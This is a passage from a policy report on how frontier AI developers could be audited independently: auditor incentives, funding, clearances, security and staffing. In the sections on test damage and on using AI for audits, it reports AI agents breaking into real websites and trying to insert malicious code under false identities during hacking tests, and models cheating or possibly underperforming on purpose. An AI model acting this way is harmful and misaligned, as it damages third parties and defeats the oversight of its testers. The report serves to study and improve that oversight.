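The new system removed about four-fifths of the false passes, though the particulate figures show that some auditors were still making up results. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement cannot have come just from better firms joining the scheme.

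The Gujarat auditors evidently could change their behaviour when their incentives changed, which seems to count against an older argument by Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But the Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and an evaluator who works inside an AI company for months has much more time to grow close to the people there.

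Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so plants closer to it had less to fear from an honest report. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average fall, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

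The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays, and repeat readings do little good on their own if leniency still wins clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

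### Would this work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets, though they caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The scheme would be hard to copy in frontier AI because, unlike with a chimney measurement, two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage auditors to guess what that team will conclude. It would be safer to repeat only tests with clear results, and to use the comparison when deciding whom to appoint next time.

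Random assignment would also make less difference for frontier AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, whereas only a few organisations could examine a frontier developer, and business ties would rule some of them out. However, random assignment mattered in Gujarat mainly because it stopped the plant from choosing or dismissing its auditor. An outside body could do the same by appointing the developer's auditor. It should appoint the auditor for several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

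The larger obstacle is legal, since the White House Accord is voluntary and a developer could refuse to let in an assigned auditor it disliked. The plants cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, and even so, about 30% failed to submit an audit report in a typical year.

### Enron's auditor

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

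Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account. A huge firm that could afford to lose any one client may still be open to pressure, because the people who do the audit may depend on that client's fees.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client and created the PCAOB to inspect their work. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms at regular intervals, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

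Most of these reforms would carry over to AI. The accord already requires an independent board committee, which could hire the auditor itself instead of leaving the choice to managers. Penalties for auditors would be harder to copy. The five largest accounting firms became four when Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. If only three or four organisations could audit a frontier developer, they would know that a regulator would be reluctant to ban one of them.

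### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because a few agencies judged a new and complicated product for a few powerful clients. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency, such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's, to rate how safe they were. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the most generous one. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's inquiry into the financial crisis.

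Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest money played a part. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team closer to the business.

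Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better reasons to protect their reputations, but conclude from recent American history that this is not enough without oversight. An AI auditor's reputation would be an even weaker safeguard than a rating agency's, because a bad mortgage rating is exposed when borrowers stop paying, while a bad safety audit might never come to light if nothing goes wrong.

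The reforms let banks keep choosing which agency rated their securities. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required banks to pay for ratings up front, so that an agency earned its fee whatever rating it gave. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final Dodd-Frank law only ordered a study of the idea.

### What the open letter asks for

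The main attempt to write such rules for AI is the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They would consider an evaluator independent only if no frontier developer owns or governs it, it has no other significant commercial business with one, and its pay does not depend on its findings.

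The rest of the letter calls for several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and access, employee-level access, and protection from retaliation. That protection includes funding arrangements that make evaluators confident they will still have money after an unflattering report.

The signatories do not object to a developer paying its evaluator. A flat fee meets the third condition, even though the evaluator may hope for another contract. Their demand for secure funding addresses that problem better, but they do not explain where the money should come from. They also do not define "significant", which matters for firms that merely use a developer's software.

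| Candidate | Result under the three conditions |
|---|---|
| Donor-funded nonprofits | METR appears to meet all three, although a developer could withdraw its free use of models. |
| Evaluators that charge fees | Apollo meets them if its fees stay flat and developers do not become major customers for its other products. |
| Big Four firms | PwC fails on commercial business, and the other three could fail too, depending on what counts as significant. |
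| Consultancies | Accenture clearly fails on commercial business. |
| Certification firms | Most would probably pass if certification were their only business with the developer. |
| Specialist testing firms | Irregular probably passes, despite relying on a small number of clients. |
| Government institutes | They pass, but the conditions do not cover political pressure. |
| Universities | They pass unless the developer also pays the university for substantial other work. |

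PwC resells OpenAI's software. It also has an alliance with Anthropic to build technology for clients with Claude, according to Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026). Apollo promotes a product called Watcher on its website, so the condition on other business could one day matter to Apollo too.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that would benefit from these conditions, since a rule that excludes Accenture removes a very large competitor. These signatories include the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI and staff from METR and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. The conditions are still reasonable, and the SEC imposes similar ones on financial auditors.

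Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that they leave out the evaluators' donors. Like Kevin Bass in his claim about METR, he traces evaluators' money through charities to investors in AI companies. He adds that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, a signatory who runs the standards group Guidelight and used to work for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspect them.

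He is right that passing money through a charity does not make it neutral. But his map shows who is connected to whom, not that any evaluator softened a finding, and he admits that he is writing more about structure and public trust than about individual conduct. A donor with shares in Anthropic may prefer a favorable report, whereas a developer that pays its evaluator can cancel the contract. A donor's holding in a developer, if large enough, should disqualify the evaluator from auditing that company.

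### Other sources of money

In a pooled fund, several developers would pay into one account, and someone else would pay the auditors from it, so no developer could punish an auditor by withholding a fee. Anthropic favours this arrangement in the long term, alongside government money. But if the contributions were voluntary, the auditors would depend on the goodwill of the whole industry, and developers have a common interest in avoiding alarming reports.

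A compulsory levy would be more secure. Listed companies and brokers already fund the PCAOB this way. But the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and has recently cut it, so the PCAOB now depends on the government instead of the companies. Direct government funding would make an auditor even more dependent on the government, because ministers who want the AI industry to grow would be paying the people who might criticise it.

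METR relies on philanthropy and planned to use its own money for its work inside Anthropic. Developers cannot cut off donations, but donors can, and they may prefer to fund research on the dangers that interest them rather than routine checks of paperwork. Donations also seem unlikely to cover every developer's audit year after year. As Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "You need an ecosystem, you need a viable business model for this."

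A law could create that business. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports a bill called the FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. The extra demand would be useful, but a law that requires an audit and lets the developer pick the auditor could also lead to false reports on a large scale, as happened in Gujarat's compulsory audit market before the trial.

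### Taking the choice away from the developer

Having a third party assign the auditor is the remedy with the best evidence. The European Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model even if the developer objects. With third-party assignment, auditors would depend on the appointing body, which could favour friends or avoid anyone likely to embarrass the government. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would help, as would fixed terms that neither the appointing body nor the developer could easily cut short.

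Mandatory rotation would do little for AI on its own. It has many supporters, including the three former SEC chairmen, and the EU now generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from inventing readings, because the plant also chose the next auditor. Each new auditor of a frontier developer would also need months to learn the company's systems, and would depend on its staff to explain them in the meantime. With so few developers, an auditor that lost one client to rotation would soon be hoping to win another, and a reputation for strictness might not help it do so.

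The letter's signatories support banning auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit, and Sarbanes-Oxley shows that such a ban can work, at least in the sense that firms follow it. The ban would stop a consultancy from softening an audit to protect a partnership worth more than its audit fee. But a firm that can sell a developer only audits will value those audits more, so the ban makes it more important that someone other than the developer decides whether to renew the auditor's contract.

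The accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, long before Congress could create a levy or an appointing body. They could still copy the best parts of the older reforms. A board committee could choose the auditor, pay several years' fees in advance and give up the right to cancel the contract over an unwelcome finding. If the company later wanted to change auditors, it could publish its reasons and let the departing auditor reply.

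## Who can be trusted with secrets and unreleased models?

A developer has to trust its auditor with three kinds of sensitive material. Trade secrets are the company's own methods and plans. OpenAI gives its outside assessors saved versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro, and a rival could save months of work by studying them. State secrets are facts a government has classified, in this field mostly about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The third kind is unreleased models, which can be dangerous in themselves, especially if the developer has switched off their safeguards for a test. A thief could misuse such a model, or it could do damage on its own.

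An auditor that protects one kind of material well may be careless with another. Government vetting, for example, does not show that someone can keep an AI agent inside a test network.

### How a security clearance works

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Applicants fill in a form about their finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and investigators check the answers. Even with a clearance, a person needs a work-related reason to see each document.

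Nobody can apply for a security clearance without a sponsor. In the United States, the sponsor must be a federal agency or a contractor that the government has already approved for classified work. A developer with classified contracts might be able to sponsor its auditor as a subcontractor, but the auditor's access to secrets would then depend on the company it was auditing. A Secret clearance often takes several months and a Top Secret one more than half a year. If a developer hires an uncleared auditor in December 2026, the auditor may have nobody cleared for the most sensitive work until the following summer.

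Britain also requires a sponsor for clearance, a government body or an approved contractor. Security Check, the usual level for regular work with secret material, often takes weeks, while Developed Vetting, for top secret material, takes months. The American government gives clearances only to citizens, with rare exceptions. Britain is more flexible about nationality but normally expects about five years' residence for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting.

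### Which parts of an audit need one

Most of an audit requires no security clearance. An auditor needs only the company's information to check release approvals, try to access the model weights without permission, and examine evidence about alignment. Much of the testing for biological misuse is also unclassified, including SecureBio's work on whether models can help with virus experiments.

An auditor needs a security clearance mainly to assess a model against threats that only governments know about. It might have to judge whether the model's advice would solve a problem that is delaying a hostile state's weapons programme, or whether the developer's network could withstand a foreign intelligence agency's newest techniques. If a developer's overall argument about risk relies on a classified test, someone also needs a clearance to read the result.

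The American government interprets the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as making information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a government document. An evaluator without a security clearance who got a model to produce a working design could end up with material they had no right to hold. Private evaluators therefore have good reason to avoid this subject.

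### Leaving the secret tests to officials

Officials who already know the secrets can do these tests instead. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested Claude for nuclear risks and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for worrying conversations.

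A private auditor could use the results of such tests without seeing the tests. The officials would write a short unclassified statement of which version of the model they tested, for how long, which safeguards were on and whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. The auditor would then check that the company had released the same version and fixed any faults the officials reported. It would also have to tell readers that it had not judged the secret tests itself.

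The public would still depend on the officials' competence and honesty, as it does with the NSA's classified cyber tests. One or two cleared members of the audit team could read the full results and confirm that the unclassified statement was fair, so the public would not have to rely only on the agency that ran the test.

### Who already has cleared staff

Government institutes can get access to secrets most easily because a government can sponsor its own employees for security clearances. UK AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, where secret work is routine. CAISI runs unclassified tests and can turn to other agencies for classified ones.

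Large firms are the best placed of the private candidates. Deloitte and Accenture have long done classified work for the American government and employ many people with clearances. But Accenture is based in Ireland and does this work through a separate American subsidiary, so Faculty's specialists in London could not automatically take part. Cleared staff may also lack the right skills. A consultant who has spent ten years on the Pentagon's payroll software may be trustworthy but unable to judge a test of whether a model could help someone make chemical weapons.

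Evaluation nonprofits are at a disadvantage because a small research group without classified contracts has no obvious sponsor for security clearances. METR runs background and reference checks when it hires, but its published policy does not mention clearances. MITRE is a nonprofit with many cleared staff, but it has worked for the American government for decades.

Universities would find it hardest to use their ordinary research teams. More than half of full-time graduate students in computer science at American universities have recently been foreign, and almost none of them could get an American security clearance. Some universities keep classified work in separate institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These could supply cleared scientists, but they don't employ most of the professors and students whose independence makes universities attractive as auditors.

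### Could evaluators take secrets to a rival?

Clearances do little to ease developers' fears about competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI worried embedded evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. El Cronista's *La iniciativa de seguridad de los líderes de IA provoca divisiones internas* reported in September that some employees at both companies also feared the plan could compromise the security of their most important technology.

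The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who spends three months reading training records will remember which ideas worked and can use that knowledge elsewhere without copying a file. But developers already run this risk with their whole workforce, who know far more, and six carefully chosen evaluators add little to it. OpenAI employees had complained for years that its controls were so lax that outsiders could obtain sensitive technical information with relative ease, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, and it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

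Developers can further reduce the risk of leaks by making evaluators work on company computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The company can then restrict copying and see who opened which file. But it may also see what the evaluators are looking for, and an employee with something to hide could learn that the evaluators were close to finding it.

Reuters reported that the companies were discussing two other measures. The first would have lab employees observe the evaluators at work. An observer might reasonably watch someone handle model weights, but should not sit in on interviews, because staff would be less willing to criticise their managers. The second would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That is sensible for individuals, but a rule covering whole organisations would have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI this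 autumn, and the few capable auditors would soon all be taken.

OpenAI already has a similar rule for subcontractors. Its *Professional services security measures* bar their staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written permission. Subcontractors must also screen staff, name everyone with access, use managed devices and report security incidents to OpenAI within 24 hours. Most of these terms would suit an auditor, although OpenAI did not write them specifically for evaluators. The exception is that subcontractors may not tell a regulator about an incident involving confidential data unless OpenAI instructs them to or the law requires it. An auditor that accepted this term could be unable to report a serious failure.

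Limits on later employment are harder to arrange. Google DeepMind has barred some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year, with senior researchers on full pay, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). British law allows such clauses if they are reasonable, but California's courts will not enforce them. An evaluator in London might therefore have to wait before joining a rival of a developer they had audited, while a METR employee in Berkeley could start the next day. Both would still have to keep the first company's secrets. A cooling-off period written into law would be safer than an agreement among developers not to hire their competitors' recent auditors, which might resemble the no-poaching agreements over which the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and others in 2010.

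A developer can also refuse to show material to an evaluator. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Withholding material protects secrets better than any employment rule, but it damages the audit more than a redaction does, because the evaluator cannot consider evidence it never saw.

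Auditors have secrets too, such as their test questions. *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask and colleagues listed in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), calls this the "dual confidentiality dilemma". Secure enclaves could protect both sides' secrets during a test.

### METR's security record

METR has published more than most evaluators about how it protects confidential material. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model may see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model can reveal who does. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, consults outside security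 experts, and runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

METR published that description in February 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server running an app whose login check failed without warning, which left it open to the internet for several days. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of model credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) said in August that it was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing, and partly because nobody was paying for the credits and the key had no spending limit.

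In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through a website for viewing test records. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some output from restricted models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

METR investigated with outside consultants and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and tightened the rules on personal equipment. METR deserves credit for explaining the failures in detail, and an auditor that has never disclosed a failure is not necessarily safer. Both incidents began outside the tightly guarded part of METR, which suggests that an auditor has to secure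 its whole organisation.

METR's SOC 2 report would have given a careful client little reassurance, because it is only a Type 1 report and does not show whether the controls worked over time. In late 2025 Apollo was still working towards the more demanding Type 2 report and towards ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security.

### When the test itself does damage

An auditor can keep every secret and still harm outsiders if a model it is testing attacks the wrong target. Irregular, a specialist testing firm, told OpenAI on 29 July that this had happened. Irregular had asked models to break into a simulated network and told them they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and one model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular had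 found no effect beyond that site's data when OpenAI (2026) described the incident in August.

Irregular also reported related incidents involving other companies' models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic blamed misconfigured third-party test environments for the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

UK AISI's incident is more troubling because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, after turning off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real targets, as Shivam reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026). Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case,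 an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

The institute had isolated the agents from its own systems, but this did not protect anyone else on the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute had also not told the agents what they were allowed to do online. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), UK AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted and promised stricter network controls and purpose-built monitoring.

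OpenAI learned of its model's part in this on 3 August, six days after the institute discovered the incident. The institute may have needed that time to work out which models had done what, but OpenAI's subcontractors would have had 24 hours to report it.

### What an auditor should have in place

Developers responded to these incidents by writing their own rules. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access, the use of reduced safeguards, and the conditions for stopping a test. Both companies have a legitimate interest in setting security requirements, but a developer could also use them to exclude an unwelcome auditor or forbid a revealing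 test. One published set of minimum requirements for all developers would be better.

That minimum should depend on what the auditor handles. Someone who reads meeting minutes on a company laptop needs vetting, training and a confidentiality agreement. An auditor that keeps a developer's secrets on its own systems should also have an independent security report that covers several months and includes every device and account. It should have alerts for unusual use too, even when the computing is free.

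Tests of dangerous models need further precautions:

- The test network blocks the internet by default, and the auditor opens only the connections the test requires.
- Before the test begins, someone checks that every target is fictional or has given permission.
- The agents receive explicit limits, but the network enforces them too.
- A person watches the test as it runs and has authority to stop it.
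- The auditor tells the developer and anyone affected within 24 hours, and remains free to tell regulators.

A small group that could not afford such a system could run its tests on the developer's computers. It would still need to check the precautions, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test that OpenAI itself was running.

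## Are there enough people who can judge this work?

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Only a small share of either group has assessed a frontier developer.

Demand for those few is growing quickly. The White House Accord's six signatories are due to hire auditors by the end of December. California passed two laws on AI evaluators in September, one creating a registry of them, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI research centre at the Wharton business school, told CNBC that the network of evaluators is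 "not robust enough right now".

### Counting the evaluators

The 2025 count used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, and their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety. It put only three organisations in the evaluation category (METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI), with 100 technical staff between them. The table compares the estimates for the main outside evaluators with newer figures where they exist.

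| Organisation | Estimate, September 2025 | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | Fewer than 50 full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | 19 | – |
| Transluce | 15 | – |
| Redwood Research | 10 | – |
| UK AISI | 50 technical, 25 governance | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | 10 | – |
| Goodfire | 29 | – |
| Vals AI | Not counted | About 30 |

The count omits SecureBio and Irregular. In comments on the post, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put the centre's technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed, and complained that the list left out Chinese groups and academics who work on safety under another name. There is some overcounting too. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

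The author estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year, which would bring it to about 730 by September 2026. The true number could be much higher, but 730 is adequate for a rough comparison. According to the table, the four nonprofits have fewer than 100 staff between them, or about 200 with UK AISI's technical staff included. That total includes some nonprofit staff who do administration or policy work.

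### Running a test or judging an argument

A good software engineer can probably learn to run an existing test in a few weeks. Learning to get a model's best performance takes longer, but an experienced colleague can teach it. Judging a company's risks from the results is much harder.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Conrad Stosz of Transluce added that risk also depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who can access it. Anyone judging a developer's whole argument therefore has to know how training shapes behaviour, what the tests missed and how the company actually uses its models. METR drew on that kind of knowledge when it asked its question about the training of Claude Opus 4.

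Nobody seems to have counted the people who can judge this work. The teams behind the published reviews are small. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument had three authors, and CNBC reports that two METR employees and a contractor made up the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. If one in four of the 200 or so outside evaluators could lead such a review, that would be about 50 people, but the one-in-four figure is a guess.

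Better figures would be cheap to collect. Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They also want to know whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That comparison would be a useful check on whether self-described auditors can judge a risk argument.

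### How many would six companies need?

Six METR employees have been working inside Anthropic since October, as CNA reported, and six people from Apollo are going to OpenAI for four months. The simplest way to extend these arrangements to all the accord's six signatories would be to send each a team of six for four months a year. This would take only 12 people, since two teams could cover all six companies in rotation. But each company would go eight months without a visit.

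Keeping six people at each of the six companies all year would take 36. That would still leave large gaps, because Apollo needs its six people just to check four claims about one danger, scheming. Three of an auditor's five tasks require AI specialists: repeating capability tests, judging evidence on alignment and safeguards, and assessing the overall argument about risk. Accountants and penetration testers could do most of the other two. Assigning six specialists to each of the three specialist tasks would take 18 people per company, or 108 for all six.

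The way banks are inspected suggests that audits would need more people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to resident bank inspectors counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects a team that size to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the company's documents.

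The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, worked inside JPMorgan Chase. Giving each of the six signatories a team of 110 would take 660 people.

| Arrangement | Specialists at each company | Total | Share of 730 technical safety workers | Share of 200 outside evaluators |
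|---|---|---|---|---|
| One four-month visit a year | 6 at a time | 12 | 2% | 6% |
| Six people all year | 6 | 36 | 5% | 18% |
| Six people for each specialist task | 18 | 108 | 15% | 54% |
| A team the size of JPMorgan's in 2012 | 110 | 660 | 90% | 330% |

The first two arrangements are possible now, though 36 people would be a serious commitment. If METR supplied them all, it would have fewer than 14 staff left for its other work. The third would take more people than the four nonprofits employ, so it would need either UK AISI's staff, who already advise the government, or many new recruits.

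There are too few eligible people for the fourth. In the 2025 count, about 90 technical safety workers were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and they could not audit their own employers. If those teams have grown at the same rate as the field, about 620 people work elsewhere, fewer than the 660 required. These calculations also assume that all six companies need audit teams of the same size, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and might need a smaller one.

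But a frontier developer may not need 110 people. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, so 110 examiners meant one for every 2,400. At that ratio, a developer with 5,000 employees would need only two. The better reason for a large team is that the work is new, and AI evaluators often have to invent their own tests, while bank examiners work from standard accounts and long-established rules.

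A large team can also look in the wrong place. The Times found that neither regulator had stationed anyone in the JPMorgan unit whose trades lost more than $6 billion that year. Eighteen specialists who can follow evidence into any part of the company would probably be more useful to a developer's board than 110 people with fixed assignments.

### Why there are so few

Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so most people who have seen such training go wrong were working for a developer at the time. Outside evaluators usually get access to a model only when it is nearly finished. The obvious people to recruit as auditors are therefore those leaving the developers.

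These recruits bring conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that recruits may still hold shares in their old company, which they usually cannot sell until a certain period has passed. A rule that auditors must own no shares in any developer would therefore exclude some of the best-qualified people for reasons they cannot control. Barring them only from auditing their old company would lose much less expertise.

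Pay draws people towards the developers. Anthropic's salaries for AI engineers in London were reportedly reaching £340,000 in the summer of 2025, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*, while UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders no more than £145,000. The typical difference may be smaller, because £340,000 is the top of a reported range, or larger, because that figure probably leaves out shares.

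According to the same article, Anthropic hired the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers of HumanLoop, a London start-up that sold businesses a platform for testing and comparing language models. Anthropic did not buy the company, and HumanLoop told its customers it would shut the platform down. HumanLoop was not a safety auditor, but its staff had skills that an auditor could have used.

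Evaluators have also joined AI developers. Tomek Korbak, then at UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, led a July 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI, which fired them this autumn. Beth Barnes of METR and Jade Leung of UK AISI moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to evaluation organisations.

Other professions limit such moves. American law bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the regulator, and makes a company's financial auditors wait a year before taking a senior finance job there. The accord contains nothing similar. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce the supply of evaluators in an already small field. If 20 people a year left developers to become evaluators, and each had to wait a year before auditing any company, the rule would keep 20 people from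 auditing at any given time. That is more than half the number needed to keep six people at every signatory. A rule that applied only to a person's former employer would let them start auditing the other five companies immediately.

### Ways to find more people

Evaluators can grow quickly when they have money. Vals AI has grown from eight employees to about 30 since the start of the year, according to CNBC, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. But given what Vals AI tests, this growth adds many more people who can run a test than people who can judge a safety argument.

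METR has grown more slowly despite its successful fundraising. If the 2025 estimate was right, it has added at most 18 people in about a year. Higher salaries cannot quickly produce more people with five years' experience, and evaluators often hire from each other, which doesn't add anyone to the field.

Groups that could audit developers also use their experts for other work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the group had made testing today's models its second priority, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future models, because today's tests cannot show what the next generation will do. The group also has a team building products that monitor coding agents, and it hoped to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of the year. The research may improve later audits, but it occupies people who could be auditing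 now.

Perhaps 2,000 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, far more than the evaluators could hire, but there are too few experienced researchers to supervise these beginners. Brundage and colleagues suggest that beginners learn on the job in teams drawn from several organisations, and that people without full qualifications do limited work such as technical analysis. They also recommend training doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and could benefit from the extra income. They think it may be hard to find enough disinterested auditors quickly without recruiting academics.

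Some beginners learn very fast. Nikola Jurkovic, the first-named author of METR's October review, joined METR straight from an undergraduate degree. One exceptional recruit is weak evidence about the average recruit, but this example shows that an evaluator doesn't need to have spent years at a developer.

Retraining security auditors would bring quicker results, because the profession is much larger and its members already know how to look for what a company has missed. They could start on information security and on checking whether safeguards ran everywhere they should have. They would need much longer to learn to judge evidence about alignment. The main benefit in the first year would be to free METR's and Apollo's researchers from work that others can do.

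Until this autumn, developers' reluctance to share information probably limited outside scrutiny more than a shortage of auditors did. Training another hundred evaluators would achieve little if companies did not give them access. But training a good evaluator takes years, while a developer can change its access rules quickly, so it makes sense to start training people before the access exists.

### Using AI for part of the audit

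Some sets of records are too large for any human team to read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take 2,000 people a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, and suggest that AI could also summarise material too sensitive for a company to show auditors directly.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of the model cheating. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

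The Hugging Face investigation was less encouraging because the researchers thought poorly of their AI agents' judgement. So far, the evidence supports using AI to find and sort suspicious records, but not to decide what they mean. There seems to be no published estimate of how many auditors such tools could replace.

A human can check a sample of the transcripts the AI cleared as harmless, but that catches only common mistakes. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen cleared transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the cleared transcripts contains a problem. Among 481 million transcripts, up to 481,000 could still contain problems. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins found in its searches, so an auditor looking for something that rare depends heavily on the AI.

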